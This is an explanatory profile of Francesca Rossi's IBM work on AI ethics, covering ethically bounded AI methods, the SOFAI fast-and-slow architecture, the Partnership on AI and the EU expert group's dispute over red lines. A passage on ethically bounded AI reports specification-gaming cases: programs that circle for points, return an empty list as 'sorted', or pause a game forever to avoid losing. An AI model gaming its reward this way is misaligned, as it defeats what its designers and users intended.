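# Francesca Rossi's work on AI ethics at IBM

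## How a researcher on preferences came to lead AI ethics at IBM

Francesca Rossi (born 1962) is an Italian computer scientist at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York State. She has led the company's work on AI ethics since 2017 and is now its Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance. Before joining IBM, she spent more than twenty years at Italian universities, where she studied how computers can represent people's requirements and preferences. She co-chairs IBM's internal AI ethics board and sits on the board of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by large technology companies in 2016. She served on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI and is a former president of AAAI, a scientific society of AI researchers.

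Despite her many posts, Rossi should not be credited with everything IBM has said about AI ethics. IBM's chief executive was already making some of the same arguments when she had been at the company for only a few months. Distinguishing her influence from mere agreement depends a good deal on dates, so this section describes her career in chronological order.

### Constraints and preferences

Rossi had a conventional and successful academic career before she had any public role in ethics. According to the curriculum vitae she drew up soon after joining IBM (Rossi, 2016), she took her doctorate at Pisa in 1993 with a thesis titled "Constraints and Concurrency". She taught there until 1998, then moved to Padua, where she became a full professor of computer science in 2001. She co-edited the *Handbook of Constraint Programming* and was president of that field's international association from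 2003 to 2007. From 2013 to 2015 she was president of IJCAI, which organizes one of the main international AI conferences.

A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet. In a school timetable, for example, no teacher can be in two rooms at once. Rossi explained to ACM (2019), the computing society, that using constraints is appealing because people only have to state the problem, and a general program called a solver looks for the answer. Most real problems also involve preferences. A teacher might prefer not to work on Friday afternoons, but mind it less if Monday were free. Preference reasoning, a branch of AI, studies how to represent such preferences compactly, learn and compare them, and combine those of several people.

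Combining them is where the mathematics gets awkward. Suppose three doctors rank three treatments. The first prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, the third C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting goes round in a circle. A theorem from the 1970s makes things worse. Take any voting rule that picks a single winner from three or more options and gives every option some chance of winning. Either one voter dictates the result, or there are situations in which a voter gains by lying about their preferences. Part of Rossi's research looked for relief in computational complexity: if finding a profitable lie would take a computer impossibly long, the rule may be safe enough in practice. (This is a limited comfort, since a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in most cases.)

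Rossi also worked on problems where some preferences are missing, since people rarely rank every option and questioning them takes time. She showed that a system could reach a good solution after asking people very few questions, in several models built on soft constraints, which are conditions that a solution may break for a penalty. From 2014 she also had a project at Padua, with a budget of 128,000 euros, on including patients' preferences in kidney transplant protocols.

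### The Radcliffe year and value alignment

In 2014 Rossi went on sabbatical to Harvard's Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study. She was one of fifty fellows from the arts, humanities, social sciences and sciences, according to Harvard Magazine's *Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study names 2014-2015 fellows* (2014), and remembers being the only computer scientist. In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022), she said that the institute pushed the fellows to work together, which she was not used to, and that the others wanted to know how AI would change the way people live and work, not hear about her latest theorem. Until then, she said, she had mostly worked on advancing AI's capabilities and had not asked herself many questions about society.

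She told much the same story to ACM ByteCast (2024), where she called the year "a pivotal moment". These recollections date from seven or more years afterwards, when AI ethics had become her job. Such a story is also good publicity for an employer, and IBM used it in a 2020 profile of her. Still, documents from 2015 support the timing. During the sabbatical Rossi joined the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In November 2015, Conn (2015), in *From the WP*, described her as a member of that board and one of 37 recipients of the institute's AI safety grants. Radcliffe was probably not the only influence, since Rossi notes that many other researchers took up these questions in the same year.

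Her $275,000 grant was for work on value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behavior accord with human values. The subject would naturally appeal to a specialist in preferences. A moral rule can take the form of a constraint, such as never recommending a treatment that the patient has refused, and a value can take the form of a priority among outcomes. People who disagree about values also present much the same difficulty as the three doctors.

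Methods for combining preferences don't fully suit ethics, because they take what people want as given and look for an acceptable compromise, whereas ethical decisions sometimes have to go against what everyone involved wants. The proposal addressed this problem directly, according to the project summary Kumar (2016) published in *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi*. Radcliffe changed Rossi's questions much more than her tools. Her team would keep the existing tools, including soft constraints and CP-nets (compact sets of conditional preference rules), and add constraints for basic ethical "laws", further principles in order of priority, and a procedure for settling conflicts between them. Where outcomes were uncertain, the system would have to keep the risk of breaking an ethical law below a limit. The team also proposed replacing ordinary preference aggregation with a "fusion" step that would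 make the agents' preferences consistent with safety constraints and with the ethical principles of both the individuals and the group.

Rossi had in mind a machine that works alongside professionals. In *How do you teach a machine to be moral?*, a 2015 article for the Washington Post, she described physicians working on a difficult case with an artificial agent that has read everything about the disease. She argued that the physicians could trust the agent only if it shared their values, so that it would not pursue a cure at the expense of the patient's well-being. Shared values would also make it easier for people and machine to compromise.

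Two years later she signed the Asilomar Principles, 23 statements on beneficial AI from a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference she attended. One is that highly autonomous systems should have goals and behaviour that align with human values. In the Future of Life Institute's *Francesca Rossi Interview*, she called this principle "closest to my heart" but said it should also cover systems that only advise, where a human makes the final decision. She also thought the problem already existed without superintelligent machines, because doctors and other professionals were working with AI. For each task, somebody had to write down which values mattered and find a way to build them in. Writing down the values is the hard part, since it assumes that the people concerned can agree on a list. Rossi acknowledged only that understanding the values "takes a lot of discussion".

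### What IBM was selling

Rossi joined IBM Research in October 2015 as a research scientist. She was formally on leave from Padua, and still described herself that way in February 2019. She said she chose a company because it let her keep publishing and also affect how people use the technology, which she thought a university could not offer. Chance may also have contributed. According to the notes to a podcast interview by IHMC, a research institute in Florida, a Wall Street Journal article that featured Rossi alongside a senior IBM manager played a part in her decision to move to the United States.

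IBM's AI at the time was sold as Watson, which began as a question-answering system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. By early 2016, it had become a family of more than 30 capabilities that customers could rent over the internet and build into their own software, according to *A Letter from the Chairman* (Rometty, 2016). Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, called the strategy "Cognitive Business". Watson had clients in 36 countries, in sectors such as health care, finance, retail and government. A separate unit, Watson Health, worked with hospitals and had bought several medical data firms. Rometty put revenue from data and analytics as a whole at $18 billion, but Fortune (2016) reported that the company would not give details of Watson's own revenue, even as it announced more transparent accounts.

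Nearly all of these customers were organisations, which made trust a commercial question. A hospital or bank that buys an AI system must answer to patients, borrowers and regulators if the system discriminates or nobody can explain what it did. In *Building Trust In Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rossi gave the example of an insurer that uses AI to detect fraudulent claims and needs to find out whether bias is affecting its decisions. She added that heavily regulated businesses often need records of how their systems reach decisions. IBM offered software for both purposes, so the article partly promotes the company's products.

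The figures in it come from a 2018 study by IBM's own business institute, which found that 82 percent of enterprises were considering AI or already moving ahead with it, and that 60 percent of those companies feared liability. The study reasonably supports the claim that worry about consequences affects buyers. Its support for the claim that ethics work would win them over is weaker, because slightly more of the companies, 63 percent, said they lacked the skills to use AI well, and fairness testing does not provide those skills. Rossi has nonetheless continued to make the commercial argument. Fortune (2021) reported her view that ethical AI is a competitive advantage, and in 2024 she listed clients' questions, along with new laws and media attention, among the reasons AI ethics had grown at IBM.

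In her February 2016 letter, Rometty also told investors that cognitive technology enhances human capabilities and does not replace them, and that the company's path depended on "above all, trust". Rossi has said both things many times since, but at the time she had been at IBM for only about four months, as a research scientist, and did not yet hold the ethics post. There is therefore no good reason to credit her with IBM's position on these two points. She did not simply adopt IBM's position either, because her 2015 article shows that she already believed in AI as a partner to human experts. Most likely, IBM hired someone whose views suited its business.

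### The ethics post

Rossi became IBM's AI Ethics Global Leader in 2017. An October 2019 introduction by IHMC (2019) suggests 2016, since it said she had held the post for three years. But the Future of Life Institute still described her as a research scientist at the time of its 2017 conference, so 2017 fits better. In 2020 she became an IBM Fellow, the company's highest technical rank.

Rossi's title has since changed from AI Ethics Global Leader to Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance, probably in 2024 or 2025. IBM's own pages do not date the change, and IBM Research's *Francesca Rossi* has the new title at the top and the old one in the biography just below. IBM's review of the ethics board's first five years, which looks back on a tool from 2024, seems to predate the change, since Rossi signed the foreword as AI Ethics Global Leader. The World Economic Forum's *Francesca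 Rossi*, with a 2025 copyright line, has the new title in its text and a version of the old one in its heading. By 2026, the speaker biography in SNF Nostos' *Francesca Rossi* had only the new title. Recent biographies also call the ethics board the board on Responsible Tech, which suggests that IBM was renaming the whole area rather than giving Rossi a different job.

Her fullest formal description of that job is in *Come supportare un approccio responsabile all’Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a statement to the Italian parliament on supporting a responsible approach to AI. Rossi said there that she was responsible for guiding the company's activities in AI ethics, from principles to concrete action in every division. She named the following parts of the work:

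- education;
- guidelines for AI developers;
- processes for assessing and managing risk;
- internal governance through the ethics board;
- partnerships with universities, other companies and global organisations.

In an interview with the Carnegie Council, Rossi said that every IBM employee takes a yearly course on business conduct, part of which covers AI ethics. Developers get much deeper training and a method for detecting and reducing bias in the models they build. She said the main difficulty with the method was making it easy to adopt and fitting it into the procedures that teams already follow. Early on, the board also wrote a glossary to define terms such as "fairness" and "explainability", because people across the company were using the same words with different meanings.

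Rossi does not have a large department. She said IBM has no AI ethics team, and that the board, its contacts in each business unit and a wider network of staff do the work instead. She sees this as a lesson for other companies, which she thinks achieve little by appointing one person and considering the matter closed. The arrangement also makes her own contribution harder to isolate, because many people shape a rule that the board adopts and a business unit carries out.

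Rossi's own part is easiest to identify in research, which has always been part of her job at IBM. When ACM asked about her responsibilities in 2019, she put leading research on value alignment first, ahead of coordinating the company's divisions and working with outside bodies. In 2022 she said her biggest project at IBM was an attempt to build machines that, like people, can switch between quick intuition and slow, careful reasoning.

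## Research on ethical limits and on fast and slow reasoning, 2015–2026

In her 2015 grant proposal, Rossi planned to adapt the tools of preference reasoning to ethics. By 2018 she and her colleagues had two working methods, one that used written rules and one that learned from examples. Rossi and Nicholas Mattei, then a colleague at IBM Research, described both in *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018). They called the methods' common aim "ethically bounded AI", meaning AI that is free to choose how to reach a goal within limits set by ethical principles.

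Rossi and Mattei wanted to keep the freedom because it sometimes lets learning systems find solutions that surprise people, as the program AlphaGo did against the Go champion Lee Sedol. But it also lets them reach their goals in ways that nobody wanted. Rossi and Mattei took examples from a list collected by researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In a boat-racing game, one program circled and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned more points than racing. A sorting program always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. Another program paused its game forever so that it could not lose.

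These are odd examples for a paper on ethics, since there is nothing immoral about an empty list. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing. The paper's example of a driver who wants to get home quickly fits better, because the goal is reasonable but the law and other people's safety rule out some ways of reaching it.

Rossi and Mattei proposed representing the user's preferences and ethical requirements separately, then combining them. A system can then measure how far the two diverge, which it could not do if its designer had mixed both into a single score. Either part could in principle use rules or learning, but each of the two existing methods used the same technique for both parts. Rossi and Mattei left open how to compare a written rule with a learned goal.

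### Measuring the distance from an ethical ranking

The rule-based method uses two CP-nets, or sets of conditional preference rules: one for the user's preferences and one for the ethical priorities. The system then works in three steps:

1. It measures the distance between the two nets.
2. If the distance is below a first threshold, it acts on the user's preferences.
3. Otherwise it goes down the user's ranking until it finds an acceptable compromise. A second threshold, on the distance between individual decisions, defines what is acceptable.

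For example, a car might have to choose a road and a speed. The user's net and the ethical net both rank the motorway above a street with a school. The user always prefers fast to slow. The ethical net ranks fast above slow on the motorway, but slow above fast on the school street. Two roads and two speeds give four possible outcomes and six pairs to compare.

| Pair of outcomes | User prefers | Ethical net prefers | Adds to distance |
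|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway fast / motorway slow | Motorway fast | Motorway fast | 0 |
| Motorway fast / school street fast | Motorway fast | Motorway fast | 0 |
| Motorway fast / school street slow | Motorway fast | Motorway fast | 0 |
| Motorway slow / school street slow | Motorway slow | Motorway slow | 0 |
| School street fast / school street slow | School street fast | School street slow | 1 |
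| Motorway slow / school street fast | No ranking | Motorway slow | 0.5 |

In a CP-net, one outcome ranks above another only if a series of single changes, each for the worse, leads from the first to the second. The user's rules leave the pair in the last row unranked because they do not determine whether a better road makes up for a lower speed. The ethical net does rank the pair, because moving from the motorway to the school street at low speed is a change for the worse, and speeding up there is another.

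The scoring comes from *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (2018), by Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, including Rossi. A pair adds 1 if the nets rank it in opposite ways, and a penalty if only one net ranks it. Dividing the total here, 1.5, by the six pairs that at least one net ranks gives a distance of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The penalty must be at least 0.5 and below 1, and the researchers used 0.5 in all their experiments. The lower limit is necessary because the distance between two nets cannot be greater than the distance measured through a third. If two nets rank a pair in opposite ways and a third does not rank it, the direct distance between the first two is 1 and the distance through the third is twice the penalty, so the penalty must be at least 0.5.

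The example also shows a weakness in the distance measure, which counts every pair equally, so several harmless agreements can outweigh one dangerous disagreement. With a first threshold of 0.3, the car would follow the user's preferences. That does no harm while the motorway is open, because both nets rank driving fast on the motorway first. If the motorway closes, though, the user's next choice is to drive fast past the school, and the car would do it. A first threshold of 0.2 would make the car look for a compromise, and a strict second threshold would then make it slow down. But a first threshold low enough to catch every dangerous case may also make the car override users over differences that don't matter.

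The distance is also hard to compute, because each additional two-way choice doubles the number of outcomes. Nine choices give 512 outcomes and more than 130,000 pairs of outcomes. Loreggia and colleagues needed about 33 seconds to compare two nets of that size exactly, and 27 milliseconds with approximations that work directly from the rules. When used to decide which of two nets was closer to a third, their two approximations were wrong in about 9 and 13 percent of cases. Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues later trained a neural network, described in *CPMetric* (2018), that estimated the distance more accurately and in less time.

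Both teams generated their CP-nets at random, the first because it lacked real data. The results therefore show how well the programs compute a distance, but not whether that distance corresponds to any moral difference people would recognize. Loreggia, Rossi, Mattei and Brent Venable addressed a more practical question in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018). They found that conforming to the ethical principles did not significantly worsen decisions, as judged by the user's own preferences.

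### Learning limits from examples

In *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (2018), Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf, Mattei and Rossi had a program learn limits from a teacher's examples, because people often recognize a violation more easily than they can write the rule. A parent, for example, may struggle to define an unsuitable film but can easily point to a few.

Their program is a contextual bandit, which learns by trial and error which action pays in which situation. (The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines.) It first goes through a teaching stage, in which it proposes actions and the teacher marks each as allowed or forbidden. Then it starts work, and from that point it sees only rewards, such as users' film ratings. For each possible action it computes

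score = *w* × expected reward + (1 − *w*) × expected acceptability

and it picks the action with the highest score. The designer sets the weight *w*. At 0 the program follows only the limits it has learned, and at 1 it follows only reward.

The researchers tested this on real film ratings. The data contained no limits, so they wrote a table of which genres suited which age groups and assigned users ages at random in line with census figures. The results below come from 50,000 recommendations made after 50,000 randomly chosen teaching examples. The shortfall is the average reward lost per recommendation compared with the best available choice.

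| Weight on reward | Limits broken | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.289 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 0.245 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.205 |
| 0.75 | 2,582 | 0.183 |
| 1 | 27,541 | about 0.18 |

A program that knew the limits in advance broke none and had a shortfall of 0.222. The learning program came close to that at a weight of 0.25, but it needed a very large number of examples. After 5,000 examples, which is far more than a parent would provide, it broke the limits 177 times even when it ignored reward completely.

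The second test used patient data on warfarin, a blood-thinning drug that is hard to dose. The researchers invented two extra patient characteristics and ruled that nobody with both should receive the drug. At a weight of 0.25, the program broke this limit in about 75 of every 1,000 decisions. In this test, the program could earn more reward only by breaking the limit, whereas in the film test it could often recommend something else the user would like.

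The method therefore does worst when obeying a limit means giving up a lot of reward, which is when the limit matters most. Its formula weighs ethical limits against reward, so a large enough reward can override a limit. That is hard to reconcile with the word "bounded". A designer who wants a firm limit can set the weight on reward to 0, but then the program stops responding to reward altogether.

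Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, extended the approach to tasks where each action affects the next. They used the video game Pac-Man and added a rule against eating ghosts, which normally earns 200 points a time. Their system learned one way of playing by trial and error, to get the highest score, and another from 100 demonstrations, by working out what goals would explain the demonstrator's moves. A bandit algorithm then chose between the two at every step.

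Over 100 games, the score-seeking way of playing averaged 1,676 points, while the rule-following way averaged 1,269 points and only 0.03 ghosts eaten per game. For moderate settings of the weight, the bandit learned to combine them sensibly, playing for points while eating a ghost was impossible and switching to the rule-following way as soon as the ghosts became edible. An observer could see which one was in control at any moment, which helps anyone who has to explain the system's behavior.

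The weight was much harder to manage, because a small adjustment could have a large effect. In this study, a weight of 0 meant reward only and 1 meant limits only, the reverse of the film study. The program ate many ghosts at weights up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22.

The demonstrations came from another program rather than from people. The researchers trained it with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, then made 3 percent of its moves random to imitate human error. The work appeared again the following year as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019). The title is rather ambitious, since sparing ghosts is an ethical value only because the researchers chose to treat it as one.

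### From moral judgment to SOFAI

In 2019 Rossi began to connect this work with psychology. *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (Rossi and Loreggia, 2019) linked the combination of preferences and ethics to "thinking fast and slow", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick intuition and deliberate reasoning. A year later, Rossi and ten others turned the idea into a research program in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano et al., 2020). They loosely compared intuition to machine learning, and deliberation to the branches of AI that use logic and search. An AI system would need both, and a way to decide when to switch between them. It might switch when the fast method failed, when a mistake would be dangerous or when somebody needed an explanation.

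The group's plan still included ethics, but as a set of open questions, such as what abilities moral judgment requires and whether particular ethical theories belong to fast or slow thinking. Rossi and others studied moral judgment separately. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) studied when people think it acceptable to jump a queue, and built a model based on preferences and on theories of fast and slow moral judgment. It predicted people's answers better than standard machine learning did. Such a model could help a machine anticipate what people will accept, though people can accept things that are wrong.

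The general design became SOFAI, short for "Slow and Fast AI". A metacognitive module, which supervises the system's own problem-solving, chooses between a fast solver and a slow one. Early versions made this choice once per problem, and researchers tested them on planning and finding routes. In *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025) replaced the single choice with a loop and called the result SOFAI-LM. Its fast solver is an ordinary language model, and its slow solver is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

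The loop runs as follows:

1. The fast model proposes an answer.
2. The metacognitive module checks it with a program written for that type of problem.
3. If the answer is wrong, the module lists the errors and may add a worked example.
4. The fast model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
5. If it still fails, or stops improving, the module hands the problem to the slow model.

One of the two test problems was graph coloring. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and the task is to color the points with a limited number of colors so that no two joined points match. In one example from the paper, the fast model gave the same color to three points all joined to each other. The module returned a list of the three conflicts and a correct coloring of just those points. On its next try, the model colored the whole graph correctly.

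The researchers generated 100 graphs of each size, from 5 to 25 points. For the other problem, they used the Python and C++ parts of DebugBench, a collection of programs with planted bugs. All the models were small, with about 8 billion parameters. The main comparison used IBM's Granite 3.3 as the fast model and a version of DeepSeek R1 as the slow one.

| Test | SOFAI-LM solved | Slow model alone solved |
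|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring, 25 points | 42% | 2% |
| DebugBench, Python | 70% | 37% |
| DebugBench, C++ | 73% | 40% |

It is less clear which system was faster. Khandelwal and colleagues give only one average time in their text, 27 seconds per 25-point graph for the best form of feedback. Elsewhere they describe the slow model as "faster on average", but then say that the fast model with feedback used much less time. Their supplementary results suggest that the answer depends on graph size and the choice of models, so they do not support a general claim that SOFAI-LM saves time. When Granite filled both roles, with its reasoning mode switched on for the slow one, the slow model was faster on graphs of 5 to 15 points, and the fast model with feedback was faster on graphs of 20 and 25. With DeepSeek as the slow model, SOFAI-LM as a whole was faster at the two largest sizes.

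The success rates are more consistent, but the comparison favors SOFAI-LM. Its fast model had up to 15 attempts, each followed by a verdict and a list of errors, while the slow model working alone got no feedback. In the debugging test, the feedback included a failing case from the hidden tests used to judge the final answer. The experiment shows that a small model with a reliable checker can beat a small reasoning model without one. To test whether the fast-and-slow design itself helps, the researchers would have to give the reasoning model the same checker and number of attempts.

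The slow solver also may not have contributed much to the graph-coloring result, since it solved only 2 percent of the largest graphs by itself. It did best on these problems when it saw only the original question, without the fast model's failed attempts, but in debugging those attempts helped. According to the researchers, this is because a bug usually needs a local repair, while one wrong color may mean redoing the whole graph.

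The design has since spread beyond IBM. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (Yan, Fabiano and Abate, 2026) uses it to plan robots' movements. The fast solver is a neural network, and the slow ones are established methods that calculate a safe path. The network is then trained on the slow solvers' successful solutions so that it can handle more cases itself. The researchers work in Shenzhen and Oxford, but Francesco Fabiano also co-wrote the 2020 paper, so the group is not quite independent of the earlier work.

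### Ethical checks and IBM products

In each of these applications, a program can check whether an answer is right by comparing the colors of connected points, running the repaired code, or confirming that a robot's path reaches the goal without a collision. Ethical questions seldom have such a test. For example, a program can't look up whether a doctor should withhold a treatment that works but would make the patient's life miserable.

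An ethical CP-net could in principle serve as the checker, with the metacognitive module rejecting answers too far from it. The SOFAI-LM experiments did not try this. It would also raise the question of who decides the ethical boundary, which Rossi and Mattei asked in 2018 but did not answer. They pointed out that values differ between cultures and change over time, and that human principles may not suit machines, which have no guilt or empathy. They suggested a broad discussion, led partly by scientific societies such as AAAI, with social scientists, policymakers and the people affected. That is sensible advice, but it does not tell engineers which preferences to encode in the ethical CP-net.

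None of these papers reports that IBM has used the methods in a product. The closest sign of commercial interest is a January 2020 patent application, "Constrained decision-making and explanation of a recommendation", by the four researchers behind the film study. It is cited in *Computing the Dirichlet-Multinomial Log-Likelihood Function* (2020), a paper on a different subject. Companies apply for patents on many ideas they never sell, so this shows only that IBM thought the method worth protecting. The researchers used Granite, an IBM product, as a component of SOFAI-LM, but nothing in their paper suggests that SOFAI-LM became part of Granite.

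## Advisory bodies and IBM's internal ethics rules, 2016–2021

Rossi and Mattei suggested in 2018 that a broad public discussion should settle AI's ethical limits. Rossi was already taking part in such a discussion through the board of the Partnership on AI, an EU expert group she had joined that June, and an ethics board she was helping to set up inside IBM. Many organizations were adopting similar principles in these years, so a resemblance between two texts is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

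### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and other large companies formed the Partnership on AI in September 2016. According to VentureBeat (2020), it grew to more than 100 member organizations, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups.

In a 2020 profile, IBM credited Rossi with leading its part in founding the Partnership on AI. She was also one of the Partnership's first directors. The Partnership described her in an old biography as IBM's representative on the board, so her work there reflects the company's position as much as her own.

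Rossi no longer has her seat at the Partnership on AI, although IBM Research's biography still lists it. In an undated notice, the Partnership thanked her for completing her term and welcomed Roslyn Docktor, who runs IBM's public policy work on technology. The notice mentions new developments in AI agents, so it probably dates from 2024 or later.

The Partnership on AI's board oversees the organization and advises its management. In December 2020, for example, its chair, Eric Horvitz, announced a change of executive director in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020). The staff write the policy papers, and VentureBeat reported that the Partnership rarely reveals which members contributed to them. By 2020 the Partnership had opposed the use of algorithms to assess defendants before trial and called for special visas for AI researchers. Rossi's seat on the board does not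 show that she shaped either position.

In October 2020 the digital rights organization Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI after about a year as a member. In its letter, Access Now complained that civil society's role was shrinking and that the Partnership had not changed how member companies behaved. It also wanted a ban on face recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership to support one.

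Terah Lyons, then the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had been running programs for only two years. She said some companies had already made "incremental choices" because of its work. For example, she said Facebook and Microsoft had joined a contest to detect deepfakes, though taking part did not require either company to give anything up. She also mentioned work on fairness and transparency but did not name the companies it had influenced.

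On face recognition, Lyons said the Partnership chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most effect. Its members would have struggled to agree anyway, because Amazon and Microsoft sold the technology while others, such as the American Civil Liberties Union, were campaigning for bans.

### The EU expert group

The European Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI on 14 June 2018. It chose 52 people from nearly 500 applicants, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). In its call for applications, the Commission had planned for no more than 30 members and stated that the group's work would not bind it. Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) listed IBM among the companies represented.

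The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. They contain seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight, so that people can make informed decisions and intervene;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency, including explanations of important decisions;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
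- accountability, including audits and ways to obtain redress.

Organizations tested the guidelines until December 2019, and the group then turned them into a checklist for developers and users of AI. It presented the checklist in July 2020. The European Commission says the group's mandate ended that month.

Little documentary evidence shows what Rossi contributed. She attended the first meeting, on 27 June 2018, but the European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) do not attribute comments to individual members. In October the group had eight rapporteurs for the guidelines, two for each part, and Rossi was not among those listed in the Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018). A month later, the Commission told every member in slides to join the core writing teams of two subgroups. Rossi may well have drafted or edited some of the guidelines, but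 nobody can show that any particular sentence is hers.

### The dispute over red lines

One of the four parts was to set out "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Its rapporteurs were Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the two men organized workshops and drew up a list that included autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

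Metzinger said that industry representatives then pushed to delete the term from the whole document. The final version contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable". It refers to tensions between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organization BEUC in the group, gave a similar account. She said Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DigitalEurope, made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

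Metzinger called this kind of process "ethics washing". In slides for a European Parliament event, he defined it as organizing ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation (Metzinger, 2019). In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an op-ed for the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text on the subject in the world.

The first of the charge's two claims is that industry had too much power in the group. Companies held 23 of the 52 seats, academia 19 and civil society 10. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry seats, or half, by including lobbying associations. Industry could not outvote everyone else, but the group was aiming for consensus, so a large minority could block a text. Two members with different backgrounds also gave similar accounts of the red lines, which makes those accounts more credible.

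At least one deletion followed pressure from academics rather than industry. A section on long-term risks, such as systems that become conscious or escape human control, was reduced to a footnote after Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group over it. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, confirmed that he had helped Metzinger with some text that the group left out. He was not a member, so his account is weak evidence of who removed what.

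The second claim, that the debate served to hold off legislation, has less support. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines. But the Commission proposed binding rules in April 2021, two years after the guidelines came out. The ethics work may have delayed regulation by some months, but it did not replace it. Metzinger also had a professional interest in the outcome, since he proposed in his slides that 12.5 percent of the planned investment go to a European ethics hub and a university network.

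Klöver and Fanta's account does not place Rossi on either side. Her research does not show her position either, since she wrote of "bounded" AI but also worked on a method that traded off limits against reward.

Some of Rossi's later remarks resembled Metzinger's views. In a passage reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he had dismissed "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. Rossi told Baram (2021), in *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, that she disliked the term "ethical AI" because ethics belongs to the people and organizations around a technology. Metzinger also told Forschung & Lehre (2021) that ethically trustworthy technology could set Europe apart from its competitors, and Rossi makes the same commercial argument for companies.

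They differ in emphasis. Metzinger wanted binding rules with democratic legitimacy, while Rossi advised companies to do more than the law requires and to avoid even legal uses of AI that would damage their clients' trust. A company can follow both, but under Rossi's advice it sets the extra limits itself.

### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The Commission said the seven requirements were guiding its work on legislation. But in 2020 Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in a Tagesspiegel Background article, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts when it published a policy paper that February.

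The preamble to the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers to the guidelines and describes their seven principles as non-binding. Several, including human oversight, robustness, data governance and transparency, correspond to legal duties for high-risk systems. The Act leaves environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes.

It also covers most of the subjects on Metzinger and Bergmann's list, with varying strictness.

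| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military uses |
| Scoring of citizens | Banned where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Identification by face recognition | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions |
| AI systems that hide what they are | People must generally be told that they are dealing with AI |

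Despite the resemblance, lawmakers may not have taken these rules from the deleted section, since campaigners and members of the European Parliament were pressing for similar limits. The rules do show that outright bans were politically possible in Europe, even though the expert group could not agree to call for them in its guidelines. As a member, Rossi shared in the group's influence on the Act, but no specific rule can be attributed to her.

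### IBM's principles

IBM announced its Principles for Trust and Transparency in 2018. The three principles are that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and insights belong to their creator, and that new technology must be transparent and explainable.

The first and third principles go back to Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive. In 2016 she told investors that AI should enhance human abilities, and at the World Economic Forum in January 2017 she presented principles on purpose, transparency and skills (TechRepublic, *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*). The principle on data ownership has no close counterpart in Rossi's research. It looks more like a promise to business customers, who might worry that IBM would use their data for its own benefit.

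Rossi could have advised on the wording, since she was working on AI ethics at IBM by then. An article from CEDA, an Australian economic policy organization, attributes the principles to the ethics board. But IBM dates the board to a year after the principles, which is hard to reconcile with CEDA's account unless an informal version of the board already existed. The safest conclusion is that Rossi agreed with the principles and later helped apply them.

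IBM also uses five "pillars": explainability, fairness, robustness, transparency and privacy. All five have equivalents in the EU guidelines, but so do the pillars or principles of many other organizations. Klöver and Fanta noted that the guidelines repeated much of what earlier checklists had recommended. IBM's pillars do not include accountability, human agency or the effects on society, which are among the subjects Rossi told Baram were "important as well". Her list was evidently broader than IBM's and closer to the EU's.

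### The AI Ethics Board

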